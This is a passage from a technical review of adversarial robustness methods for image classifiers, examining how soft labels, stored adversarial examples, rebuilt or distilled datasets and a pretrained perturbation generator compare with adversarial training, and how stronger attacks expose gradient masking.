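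No pair gave useful protection at the usual ℓ∞ budget. DeepAugment with StyleAug kept 0.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 all three pairs kept about 0.1% or less. The paper gives higher CIFAR-10 figures for the two AugMix pairs, equivalent to 5.85% and 3.66%. These are probably copying errors, because the same two numbers, with the same bracketed gains, appear in the row for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-100, and the gains are arithmetically correct only in that row.

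Wang and colleagues report far higher figures for models trained with soft labels and combinations of ordinary augmentations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 19.18% with RandomErasing alone and 33.58% with RandomErasing and AugMix together. They call this synergy, but the paper has no PGD result for AugMix alone with soft labels, so AugMix might account for most of the 33.58%.

In their FGSM results, the network with soft labels and no added augmentation kept 16.67% accuracy. RandomErasing raised that to 41.56%, AugMix to 44.15% and the two together to 46.93%. The combination gained 30.26 points, much less than the 52.37 points from adding the separate gains of 24.89 and 27.48. The second augmentation therefore helped a little, but the result is the opposite of synergy. RandAugment with AugMix gives almost the same result, with a combined gain of 30.49 points against a sum of 54.29. One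 augmentation with soft labels already gave most of the accuracy of these combinations, and soft labels can make a network look more robust than it is.

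## Soft labels and the robustness figures they raise

An ordinary training label puts all its probability on one class, while a soft label leaves some for the others. The target for a picture of a cat might be 90% "cat", with the remaining 10% spread over nine wrong classes. Soft labels take almost no extra computation and barely affect clean accuracy, yet they can raise accuracy under FGSM or PGD by tens of percentage points. Most of that increase disappears under better attacks, at least if the network was not adversarially trained.

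### The gap between scores that soft labels favour

Label smoothing is the simplest way to make soft labels. With K classes and a smoothing factor λ, Wang and colleagues define the target for class i as

$$y_{\text{soft},i} = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct class} \\ \dfrac{\lambda}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets. A network computes its probabilities from its raw scores z (also called logits), and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The best gap between the correct class y and any wrong class is therefore

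$$z_y - z_i = \log\frac{(1-\lambda)(K-1)}{\lambda}$$

For ten classes, the best gap between the scores is about 4.4 when λ is 0.1 and about 2.6 when λ is 0.4. With an ordinary hard label, λ is zero and the best gap is infinite, so widening the gap always lowers the training loss.

Trained networks follow this closely. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that raw scores ranged from about −5 to 15 with hard labels, −0.35 to 2.5 with a smoothing factor of 0.4, and −0.08 to 0.7 with a factor of 0.9. Their version of label smoothing returns a small share of the removed probability to the correct class, so the best gaps for those two factors are 2.8 and 0.75.

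Mixing augmentations soften labels too. If an image is 70% cat and 30% truck, the best logit gap between those two classes is log(0.7/0.3), or only about 0.85.

### Why a smaller gap may not help

A smaller gap doesn't make a network harder to attack by itself. If the network were linear around an image, an ℓ∞ attack could change the answer to a wrong class k once its budget reached

$$\epsilon = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)\|_1}$$

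Dividing all the scores by ten makes both the gap and the gradient ten times smaller, so their ratio doesn't change and the attacker needs the same budget as before. Soft labels help only if they shrink the gradient by a larger factor than the gap. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) uses this condition to argue that smoothing makes networks more robust, but prints it with a 1 in place of the gap, which makes any reduction in the gradient look like a gain in robustness.

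The loss gradient also has to stay small throughout the perturbation budget. Naseer, Khan and colleagues argue in *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) that label smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training images, so an attack gets weak or misleading gradients there even though adversarial perturbations still exist a little further away.

Suppose the gap between two scores is 4.4 at the original image. As an attacker changes the image in the worst direction, the gap stays the same for the first three levels and then falls by one per level. The network's prediction changes after 7.4 levels, within the usual budget of 8, but the gradient at the original image is zero. PGD's random start helps little because random noise hardly moves the image in the worst direction.

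This would explain why the starting point and step size of an attack matter so much for these networks. Fu and colleagues offer a similar one-dimensional picture, but say they don't know why label smoothing changes a network this way.

### What soft labels add to augmentation

For each augmentation, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without soft labels. The table shows accuracy under FGSM and the change in clean accuracy.

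| Augmentation | FGSM accuracy, no soft labels | FGSM accuracy, soft labels | Gain under FGSM | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.60% | 16.67% | +12.07 | +0.29 |
| RandomErasing | 5.59% | 41.56% | +35.97 | +0.31 |
| RandAugment | 6.37% | 43.48% | +37.11 | −0.20 |
| AutoAugment | 6.11% | 41.50% | +35.39 | +0.53 |
| AugMix | 3.75% | 44.15% | +40.40 | +0.27 |
| CutMix | 14.52% | 21.14% | +6.62 | +1.29 |
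| MixUp | 3.91% | 21.14% | +17.23 | +0.04 |
| Gmix | 5.59% | 31.74% | +26.15 | −0.54 |
| Hmix | 4.21% | 25.05% | +20.84 | −0.61 |

Without soft labels, MixUp did slightly worse than no added augmentation, so its apparent robustness came from the labels, not the blended images. Only CutMix helped much without soft labels. Its result with them is doubtful because the paper lists the same clean and FGSM accuracy for CutMix and MixUp. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

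Soft labels and augmentation together raised accuracy under FGSM by more than the sum of their separate gains. The plain network scored 4.60%. RandAugment alone added 1.77 points, soft labels alone added 12.07, and the two together added 38.88. One explanation is that soft labels make the network's predictions more stable and augmentation extends this stability to more varied images. But augmentation could equally widen the flat region around each image in which FGSM finds no useful gradient, which would also raise accuracy under FGSM.

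With soft labels, accuracy under PGD is about half of what it is under FGSM. RandAugment falls from 43.48% to 22.11%, and RandomErasing from 41.56% to 19.18%. The PGD figures are still well above the 3.72% and 0.80% measured without soft labels. Whether the difference is real robustness depends on how well PGD works on networks trained with soft labels.

### The case for real robustness

Goibert and Dohmatob make the fullest case that soft labels protect a network. They prove that training on soft labels amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the gaps between scores. They also test several ways of distributing the probability taken from the correct class. Standard label smoothing spreads it evenly, their "adversarial" version gives all of it to the class with the lowest score, and Boltzmann smoothing lies between the two.

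Their best evidence comes from an artificial task in which gradient masking is impossible. The classifier is linear, so they can calculate its accuracy under the worst attack with a formula instead of running an attack. The features differ in how strongly they indicate the class. The classifier with the best clean accuracy gives them all equal weight, while the most robust one ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than the attacker's budget. Adversarial label smoothing gave more weight to the stronger features, which made the classifier more accurate under attack with little effect on clean accuracy. However, the task had at most 100 features, and a linear classifier can't have the flat regions that cause trouble in deep networks.

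The results for deep networks are less convincing. With Boltzmann smoothing at a factor of 0.4, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 45.0% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels). Under BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly, it kept 26.5%, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network. It also kept 23.1% under C&W, but Goibert and Dohmatob note that they ran too few iterations and that more would have broken the model. They set no budget for C&W, so images that survived did so mostly because the search failed.

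Their MNIST results show a clearer sign of a failed attack. With a smoothing factor of only 0.005, one network kept 83.5% accuracy under BIM when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 20% of the brightness range, and 83.4% when that limit was doubled to 40%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 49.8% between the same two limits, as one would expect when an attack works.

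Some newer evidence favours light smoothing outside image classification. *DeepTrust* (2025) trains a malware detector on labels blended with the predictions of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Blending in 10% or 20% of the predictions made the detector more robust, while much larger shares made it less robust. The attacks changed software features instead of colour values, so these results provide little evidence about the flat regions around images.

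### Better attacks remove the gain

Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9 and no adversarial training. They chose that factor because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. The table compares the network with one trained by PGD-AT at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
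| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, loss on raw scores | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD computed on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Under 20-step PGD, label smoothing beats adversarial training (PGD-AT) by more than 23 points, and its clean accuracy is also much higher. However, ODI breaks label smoothing almost completely. ODI also uses PGD steps, but restarts 20 times from points chosen to produce very different scores. MultiTargeted restarts 18 times, changing the wrong class it targets. None of these attacks lowers PGD-AT's accuracy much more than two points below its result under 20-step PGD.

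The table also contains two of the usual signs of gradient masking. FGSM does more damage than 20-step PGD, and perturbations computed on a different, undefended network do more damage than those computed on the smoothed network itself. Under a C&W attack with an ℓ2 budget of 140/255, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search began at the original image but 8.49% when it began at a black one, whereas PGD-AT's results for the two starts differed by only one point.

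Fu and colleagues still suggest label smoothing when someone needs a weak defence quickly. Their transferred attack makes that hard to recommend, because an attacker without access to the smoothed network could train an ordinary network, attack it and reuse the perturbations on the smoothed one.

An earlier dispute over penalties on raw scores had a similar outcome. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training networks to give similar scores to pairs of images, and reported that pairing only unaltered images was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. They also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large scores and so acts much like label smoothing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with both methods, adding Gaussian noise to the images as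 the original method required. They then attacked these networks using larger PGD steps, more iterations and many random starts.

On MNIST, accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% under default PGD to 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, and accuracy with pairing of unaltered images fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. Accuracy with adversarial training fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, logit squeezing scored higher than adversarial training under default PGD (27.0% against 16.0%) but lower under the strongest attack (1.7% against 6.7%). Plots of the loss around test images showed many separate peaks, and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a successful attack.

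Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that combining Gaussian noise with label smoothing or logit squeezing doesn't make networks more robust. They measured the curvature of the loss surface, which should be small for a robust model, and used black-box attacks to check for misleading gradients. Some of the false defences they tested performed up to 32% worse under their evaluation method than under earlier ones.

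Naseer and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training. Their program adds random noise of up to six times the perturbation budget, takes an FGSM step and clips the result back to the budget. If the step is as long as the budget, the clipped perturbation moves on average only a sixth as far in the attack's direction as plain FGSM. That makes the method close to training on random noise. Without label smoothing, the ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Raising the smoothing factor to 0.75 while processing the training images the same way increased accuracy to about 75%.

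### Which tests can settle the question

Transferring an attack from an ordinary network is the simplest test. It takes one extra training run and doesn't depend on the defended network's gradients. A low result, such as Fu and colleagues' 8.15%, rules out substantial robustness, but a high result is much weaker evidence of robustness because an attack designed for the defended network might still succeed.

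An attack on a network trained with label smoothing needs more than a loss computed from raw scores instead of probabilities. Such a loss helps against overconfident networks, like the classifiers for voting data in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Label smoothing prevents such extreme confidence, so networks trained with it have a different problem. In Fu and colleagues' test, switching PGD to a loss on raw scores lowered the network's accuracy by less than a point.

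Gradient-free attacks aren't always enough either. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the effects of small random changes, and it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. A bumpy loss surface also makes such local estimates unreliable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, its results are unlikely to be inflated. That argument is stronger for AutoAttack's full set of four attacks, which use different searches and losses, than for any gradient-free attack alone.

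Fu and colleagues ran only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so their smoothed network's accuracy under all four would be at most about 6.86%.

The published tests of Wang and colleagues' soft-label networks include neither AutoAttack nor transferred attacks. The 22.11% accuracy that RandAugment kept under PGD could still include some real robustness, especially if the smoothing was light, but it is weak evidence because a network with 74.83% under PGD turned out to have almost no real robustness. PGD did more damage than FGSM, as it should, but this adds little support. Naseer and colleagues point out that published defences built on label smoothing generally pass such checks and still lose much of their accuracy to an attack guided by another network's gradients.

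### Soft labels inside adversarial training

The evidence for soft labels is better when they are used with adversarial training than when they replace it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes two common ways of refining the labels. In distillation, the network learns partly from the correct label and partly from the probabilities that an already trained second network gives for the same perturbed image. Temporal ensembling uses an average of the network's own earlier predictions. Both methods improve adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images, but no single explanation covers both benefits.

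An earlier method, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), changes the label as well as the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the label. Label smoothing is the special case in which that gradient is the same for every wrong class.

The effect of smoothing depends on how much is used and which labels are smoothed. Naseer and colleagues cite work by Pang and others in which moderate smoothing improved adversarial training and heavy smoothing harmed it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports an experiment that added images labelled by another classifier and smoothed only those images' labels, with the aim of reducing the effect of wrong labels. Smoothing lowered robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount used.

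All the models in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark used label smoothing with a factor of 0.4, so the results give some idea of how much soft labels inflate the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD. PGD-AT with weight averaging had 54.17% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 50.49% under AutoAttack, a drop of 3.7 points. Croce and Hein had measured a drop of 3 points for the standard PGD-trained network, so smoothing doesn't seem to inflate the PGD result much here.

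The drops were larger for single-step methods, at 5.3 points for N-FGSM, 6.0 for LIET and 13.1 for SSAT. This fits Naseer and colleagues' finding that the masking effect of label smoothing shrinks considerably when training uses ten attack steps instead of one. But Pan and Yao didn't train the same methods with hard labels, so the single-step attacks alone may explain the larger drops.

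## Adversarial examples prepared before training

Unlike soft labels and ordinary augmentations, adversarial training exposes a model to adversarial perturbations, but it computes new ones at every step. Computing them once before training and reusing them requires much less computation. A ten-step attack on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes half a million pairs of forward and backward passes, while PGD-AT needs about 50 million pairs for its attacks over 100 epochs. The same perturbations could also be used to train many models. They can be supplied as altered images, a rebuilt training set or, as in the Universal Adversarial Augmenter of 2025, a network that generates them. Stored images and rebuilt datasets have so far protected models much less than adversarial training does, and the most impressive results fell sharply under AutoAttack.

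### Why stored examples lose force

The final model doesn't exist yet when somebody prepares the perturbations, so they have to target another model. If g is that other model and δ_g(x) is the perturbation that fools it on image x, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_g(x)), y\big) \Big]$$

A stored perturbation usually produces a lower loss than the worst one allowed, so a model can do well on every stored example and still fail against a newly computed attack.

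Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit gives an idea of the difference. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of a unit with weights w, but computed the changes for a unit with weights v:

$$\text{stored: } \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) \qquad\qquad \text{fresh: } \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If all the weights in w have the same size and 60% of them have the same sign as in v, then 60% of the stored changes raise the score and 40% lower it. The stored perturbation is therefore only a fifth as strong as a fresh one, so 8 levels of it have the same effect as 1.6 levels of a fresh attack. Training can weaken it further, because the loss on the stored examples falls as the weights change to make the stored changes cancel out. A fresh attack uses the signs of the new weights, so it keeps its full strength as long as the weights keep their size.

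Real networks behave more alike than networks with unrelated weights would, and a perturbation that fools one often fools another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this happens because different networks learn similar fragile features from the same data. Stored perturbations therefore remain partly effective, at least early in training.

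Reused perturbations work better if they are updated during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next and improves it against the current model. Because the model changes little between epochs, even one gradient step per epoch adds up to a strong attack after many epochs. This reduces the number of attack steps but still requires an attack in every epoch.

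### Perturbations borrowed from other models

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, saw an advantage in computing perturbations on a separate model with fixed weights, because the network in training can't weaken them. They found that ImageNet networks trained with a single-step attack had learned to make the attack produce weaker perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could cause, but after single-step adversarial training it reached only 7%.

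Ensemble adversarial training starts with one or more trained networks. For each batch, the program randomly picks either one of these fixed networks or the current model and attacks it, then replaces half the images in the batch with the perturbed versions. The attack is a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest score, with a perturbation budget of up to 16/256. The method is only partly offline because some perturbations still come from the current model.

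The table gives ImageNet accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates. The one-step attack uses the tested model's own gradients. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among attacks transferred from other networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
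| | Single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| | Single-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training raised accuracy against transferred attacks by 7 to 8 points compared with single-step training, and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 2 points. It didn't help against stronger white-box attacks. After single-step training, Inception v3 had 35.2% accuracy when the attacker took a small random step before the gradient step, and 41.7% when the attacker took two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues report similar results for ensemble training.

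Adding a third fixed network to Inception v3's training reduced the current model's share of the perturbed batches from a third to a quarter. Accuracy under the one-step white-box attack fell by more than 13 points, which shows how much the fresh perturbations had contributed, while accuracy under transferred attacks rose by only 0.6 points. Training on stored perturbations alone would probably do even worse against a white-box attacker.

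The method also did well in a public competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. In the first round, where attackers had no access to the models, the Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries, with 95.3% accuracy on perturbed images that the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so others could attack it directly. Another team randomly changed each image before passing it to this network, and the combination kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The overall winner had higher average accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

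Ensemble training can need more computation than single-step training, even if the program computes the fixed networks' gradients in advance. With two fixed networks, only one batch in three then needs a fresh attack, but Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge with ensemble training and 187 with single-step training. If both methods perturb half of every batch, the ensemble version needs about 16% more passes in total, not counting those used to train the fixed networks. Smaller batches caused part of the delay. Tramèr and colleagues used them because they kept all the networks in memory instead of computing the gradients in advance.

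Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, also object that each added fixed network requires more resources. They save copies (checkpoints) of the model during its own training and use them as additional sources of perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they computed FGSM perturbations on checkpoints from whole training runs and recorded the lowest accuracy. Their method did significantly better than ensemble adversarial training over a wide range of perturbation budgets. A network trained with ordinary FGSM was most vulnerable to perturbations from early checkpoints of its own training run. The comparison used only FGSM, so it doesn't show which method resists PGD better. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), still lists the one-step attack with a random start as a way around ensemble adversarial training.

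Robustness to transferred perturbations is useful if an attacker can't query the model. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can submit images and see the scores could estimate the gradient from small changes to the input.

### Stored examples for text

Most attacks on text classifiers replace words with near-synonyms or add typing errors, because a word can't be shifted by a few levels as a pixel can. A common defence is to generate such altered sentences in advance and train on them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested this defence on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. They generated up to four altered versions of each training sentence, kept the original label and fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, on both the original and altered sentences.

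Without stored adversarial examples, the model lost an average of 81.73% of its clean accuracy across three attacks, falling from 92.09% to about 17%. Stored examples reduced the loss, but the improvement levelled off at around three or four per sentence. The later examples may have mostly exposed the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, though the experiment doesn't test this.

PURE, the method the paper proposes, did better than any number of stored examples. It works on the vectors BERT computes for the words in a sentence, and removes the direction in which they vary most. It uses no adversarial examples and reduced the loss to 58.35%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 38% under attack. All three attacks predate 2021, so newer ones might do more damage.

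Storing examples can also take more time than it saves. The attacks averaged between 41 and 128 queries to the ordinary BERT model per successful attack on an SST-2 sentence. Storing four versions of each sentence then makes the training set five times as large, so every epoch takes about five times as long. In the same paper, adversarial training that perturbed the word vectors with five gradient steps took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, although this was measured on a different dataset. Storing one version per sentence would still be faster than adversarial training, since it only doubles the length of an epoch.

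### A training set rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues replaced the training images instead of adding perturbed copies. If a network learns fragile features because they help it classify the training images, then ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the fragile features of a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to filter them out.

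The network turns each image x into a list of numbers, g(x), from which its last layer computes the class scores. For every CIFAR-10 training image, the program starts with a different, randomly chosen image and changes it step by step to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

The new image x_r gets the same label as x. Suppose x shows a cat and the starting image shows a truck. The program changes the truck picture until the robust network's representation of it nearly matches that of the cat picture. Features that the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the truck picture. Since the program picks starting images without regard to the label, those features don't help a new network predict the label.

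The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks are PGD with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from other images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

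Ordinary training produced a far more robust model from the rebuilt images than from the originals. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images with an ordinary network, and a model trained on those kept only 0.82% accuracy at the smaller attack budget, so the gain came from using a robust network. But the model trained on the robust network's images was still much less robust than that network, and it lost more clean accuracy.

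At a budget of 0.25, overfitting accounted for about half of the loss in robustness, and differences between rebuilt and ordinary images accounted for the other half. The model kept 77.33% accuracy on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on new rebuilt images and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

Rebuilding the dataset requires adversarially training a robust network first. The rebuilding then took 1,000 gradient steps per image, or 50 million forward-backward passes for the whole training set, as many as the attack steps in 100 epochs of ten-step PGD-AT. Starting from noise took ten times as many steps. The dataset could save computation only if many people trained models on it, and they would all have to accept the lower robustness.

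Ilyas and colleagues tested their model carefully by the standards of 2019. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried the C&W loss, and accuracy never fell by more than 2%. But both attacks follow the gradient of the model under test.

### Optimising the training set itself

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, looked for a dataset that would make ordinary training produce a robust model, without starting from a robust network. To do this, one has to know how a change to a training image affects the finished model. That is very hard to compute for a normal network, so they used kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image directly from the training images X and their labels Y:

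$$\hat f(x) = K(x, X)^{\top} K(X, X)^{-1}\, Y$$

K measures how similar two images are. The researchers used neural tangent kernels, which make this formula describe a trained network of infinite width. The formula has no weights to train, so a program can compute directly how each colour value in the training images affects the prediction.

Their algorithm, adv-KIP, starts with a sample of training images, 40,000 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. It repeats three steps:

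1. Draw another set of training images to stand in for test images.
2. Attack these with PGD, using the current kernel classifier.
3. Change the 40,000 images, and optionally their labels, so that the classifier does better on the attacked ones.

The attack targets the current classifier while the algorithm prepares the dataset, and stops once the dataset is finished. The best kernel classifier on CIFAR-10 had 60.14% accuracy on clean images and 36.30% under PGD attack at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

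Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the optimised images. The table compares these networks with adversarially trained networks of the same design, both tested at 8/255.

| Network | Optimised data: clean | Optimised data: PGD | Optimised data: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: PGD | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
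| Simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, three of the four networks were at least about twice as accurate as adversarially trained networks, and they also had higher clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all of them to less than 1%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from about 97% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network kept 88.77%.

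The networks had become so confident on the images they classified correctly that the gradient almost vanished. The simple CNN kept 66.33% accuracy against AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD attack, but only 0.00% against its targeted attack and 0.03% against Square Attack. Tsilivis and colleagues note that researchers had mostly seen this kind of failure in defences with random or non-differentiable parts, but here the training images alone caused it.

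The simple CNN's accuracy under PGD started to rise only after about 250 epochs, when its training loss had already reached zero. This fits the explanation, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training mostly makes it more confident. The late rise also makes the method slow. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on 40,000 images for up to 2,000 epochs, or 80 million pairs of forward and backward passes. PGD-AT needs about 55 million for 100 epochs on the full training set with ten attack steps. With these settings, the optimised dataset saved no computation, even before counting the computation needed to make it.

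### The rebuilt dataset under stronger attacks

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on networks trained with Ilyas and colleagues' published dataset. At an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), the simple CNN's accuracy fell from 63.73% under PGD to 0.47% under AutoAttack, and VGG11's fell from 47.49% to 6.94%. At half that budget, VGG11's accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.33%, and the other three networks scored between 7% and 11%. The dataset may therefore give a little real robustness against very small changes. The original 48% came from a different, larger network, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

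They also used a network adversarially trained under the ℓ∞ norm to make a new version of the dataset. At a perturbation size of 8/255, no network trained on it reached more than 0.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the simple CNN reached 52.91% under PGD.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and trained networks on them in four ways, three of them without labels. The robust images were useful for ordinary classification with all four methods, but they gave little protection against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues also conclude that the training data can't be the only source of the weakness, and that the model has to be addressed too.

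Tsilivis and colleagues leave open why optimising the data fails where optimising the weights succeeds. This may be partly because a dataset specifies the correct label only at certain points, so a network can fit every label and still change its prediction a short distance away. PGD-AT searches the area around each image for such changes throughout training, while standard training on a finished dataset includes no such search.

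### Distilled datasets

The newest attempts aim to cut the training time of each new model much further through dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. Compression doesn't make a model robust by itself. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested an ordinary distillation method on CIFAR-10, the resulting kernel classifiers had no more than 2.5% accuracy under FGSM.

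*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) adversarially trains several networks and records how their weights change. It then adjusts the synthetic images until ordinary training on them moves a network's weights along a similar path. A running average of the weights smooths the path, making it easier to follow. The paper reports better robustness without adversarially training the final model, and describes the work as an exploratory step. As with Ilyas and colleagues' dataset, the adversarial training happens beforehand, but here the computation saved by training later models on so few images could offset it sooner.

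Another method, GUARD, does not use adversarial training. It penalises curvature in the loss while making the synthetic images, which lowers an upper bound on the loss an attack can cause. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, credits GUARD with better robustness for little extra computation, but describes adversarial robustness in dataset distillation as relatively underexplored. The DD-RobustBench benchmark now compares distillation methods under attack on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After the collapse of adv-KIP, results under AutoAttack matter most for these methods. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) still questions in its subtitle whether distilled datasets are "truly robust".

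## The Universal Adversarial Augmenter combined with other augmentations

In their 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues train a network to produce perturbations, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), once, before training the final model. Stored images, rebuilt datasets and distilled datasets instead fix the training examples in advance. Combined with soft labels and two ordinary augmentations, RandomErasing and AugMix, UAA gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% accuracy under PGD, in about two thirds of the time PGD-AT took. If these figures are correct, UAA does far better than ordinary augmentation alone. But some of them contradict each other, and they report no AutoAttack result.

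### How the augmenter works

In this field, "universal" usually describes one fixed pattern that fools a classifier on most images. With UAA, only the network is universal. It takes an image and returns a perturbation made for that image. Preparing and using it takes four steps:

1. Start with a perturbation network (the generator) and a separate classifier.
2. For one epoch, adjust the generator's weights so that its perturbations raise the classifier's loss.
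3. Reset the classifier's weights and repeat, for ten epochs in all.
4. Freeze the generator and use it as an augmentation while training the final model.

Writing the generator as G with weights φ, the temporary classifier as g and the final model as f, the two stages amount to

$$\text{first: } \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\,L\big(g(x+G_\phi(x)),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{then: } \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+G_\phi(x)),\,y\big)$$

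No colour value may change by more than ε in either stage. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.03 of the colour range, or about 7.7 levels, which is close to the usual test budget of 8.

The resets keep the generator from specialising in one classifier. A perturbation computed for one set of weights is much less effective on another, as the linear unit with 60% matching signs illustrated, so a generator trained against ten classifiers in turn has to find changes that work on more than one. Each classifier lasts only one epoch, so the generator mostly learns to fool networks early in training. This may be less of a handicap than it seems, since Vivek and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM was most vulnerable to perturbations from early checkpoints of its own training.

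Wang and colleagues tried training the generator for 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs and chose 10. Training it for too long made the final model worse. This is a little surprising, because each extra epoch adds another classifier for the generator to fool.

Once frozen, the generator needs only one forward pass per image, whereas the attack in PGD-AT takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Unlike a stored perturbation, the generator's output can also adapt to the flips, erased squares or colour changes made by the other augmentations. However, the generator isn't trained against the final model, so its perturbations don't get stronger as that model learns to resist them.

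Training on perturbations borrowed from a finished model can give little protection, as an earlier defence shows. Athalye and colleagues describe cascade adversarial training, in which Na and others trained one model, attacked it with many-step attacks, and added the results to the training set of a second model, which also trained on fresh single-step perturbations. Athalye's group found no obfuscated gradients in this defence, but it kept only 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015, about half the usual one.

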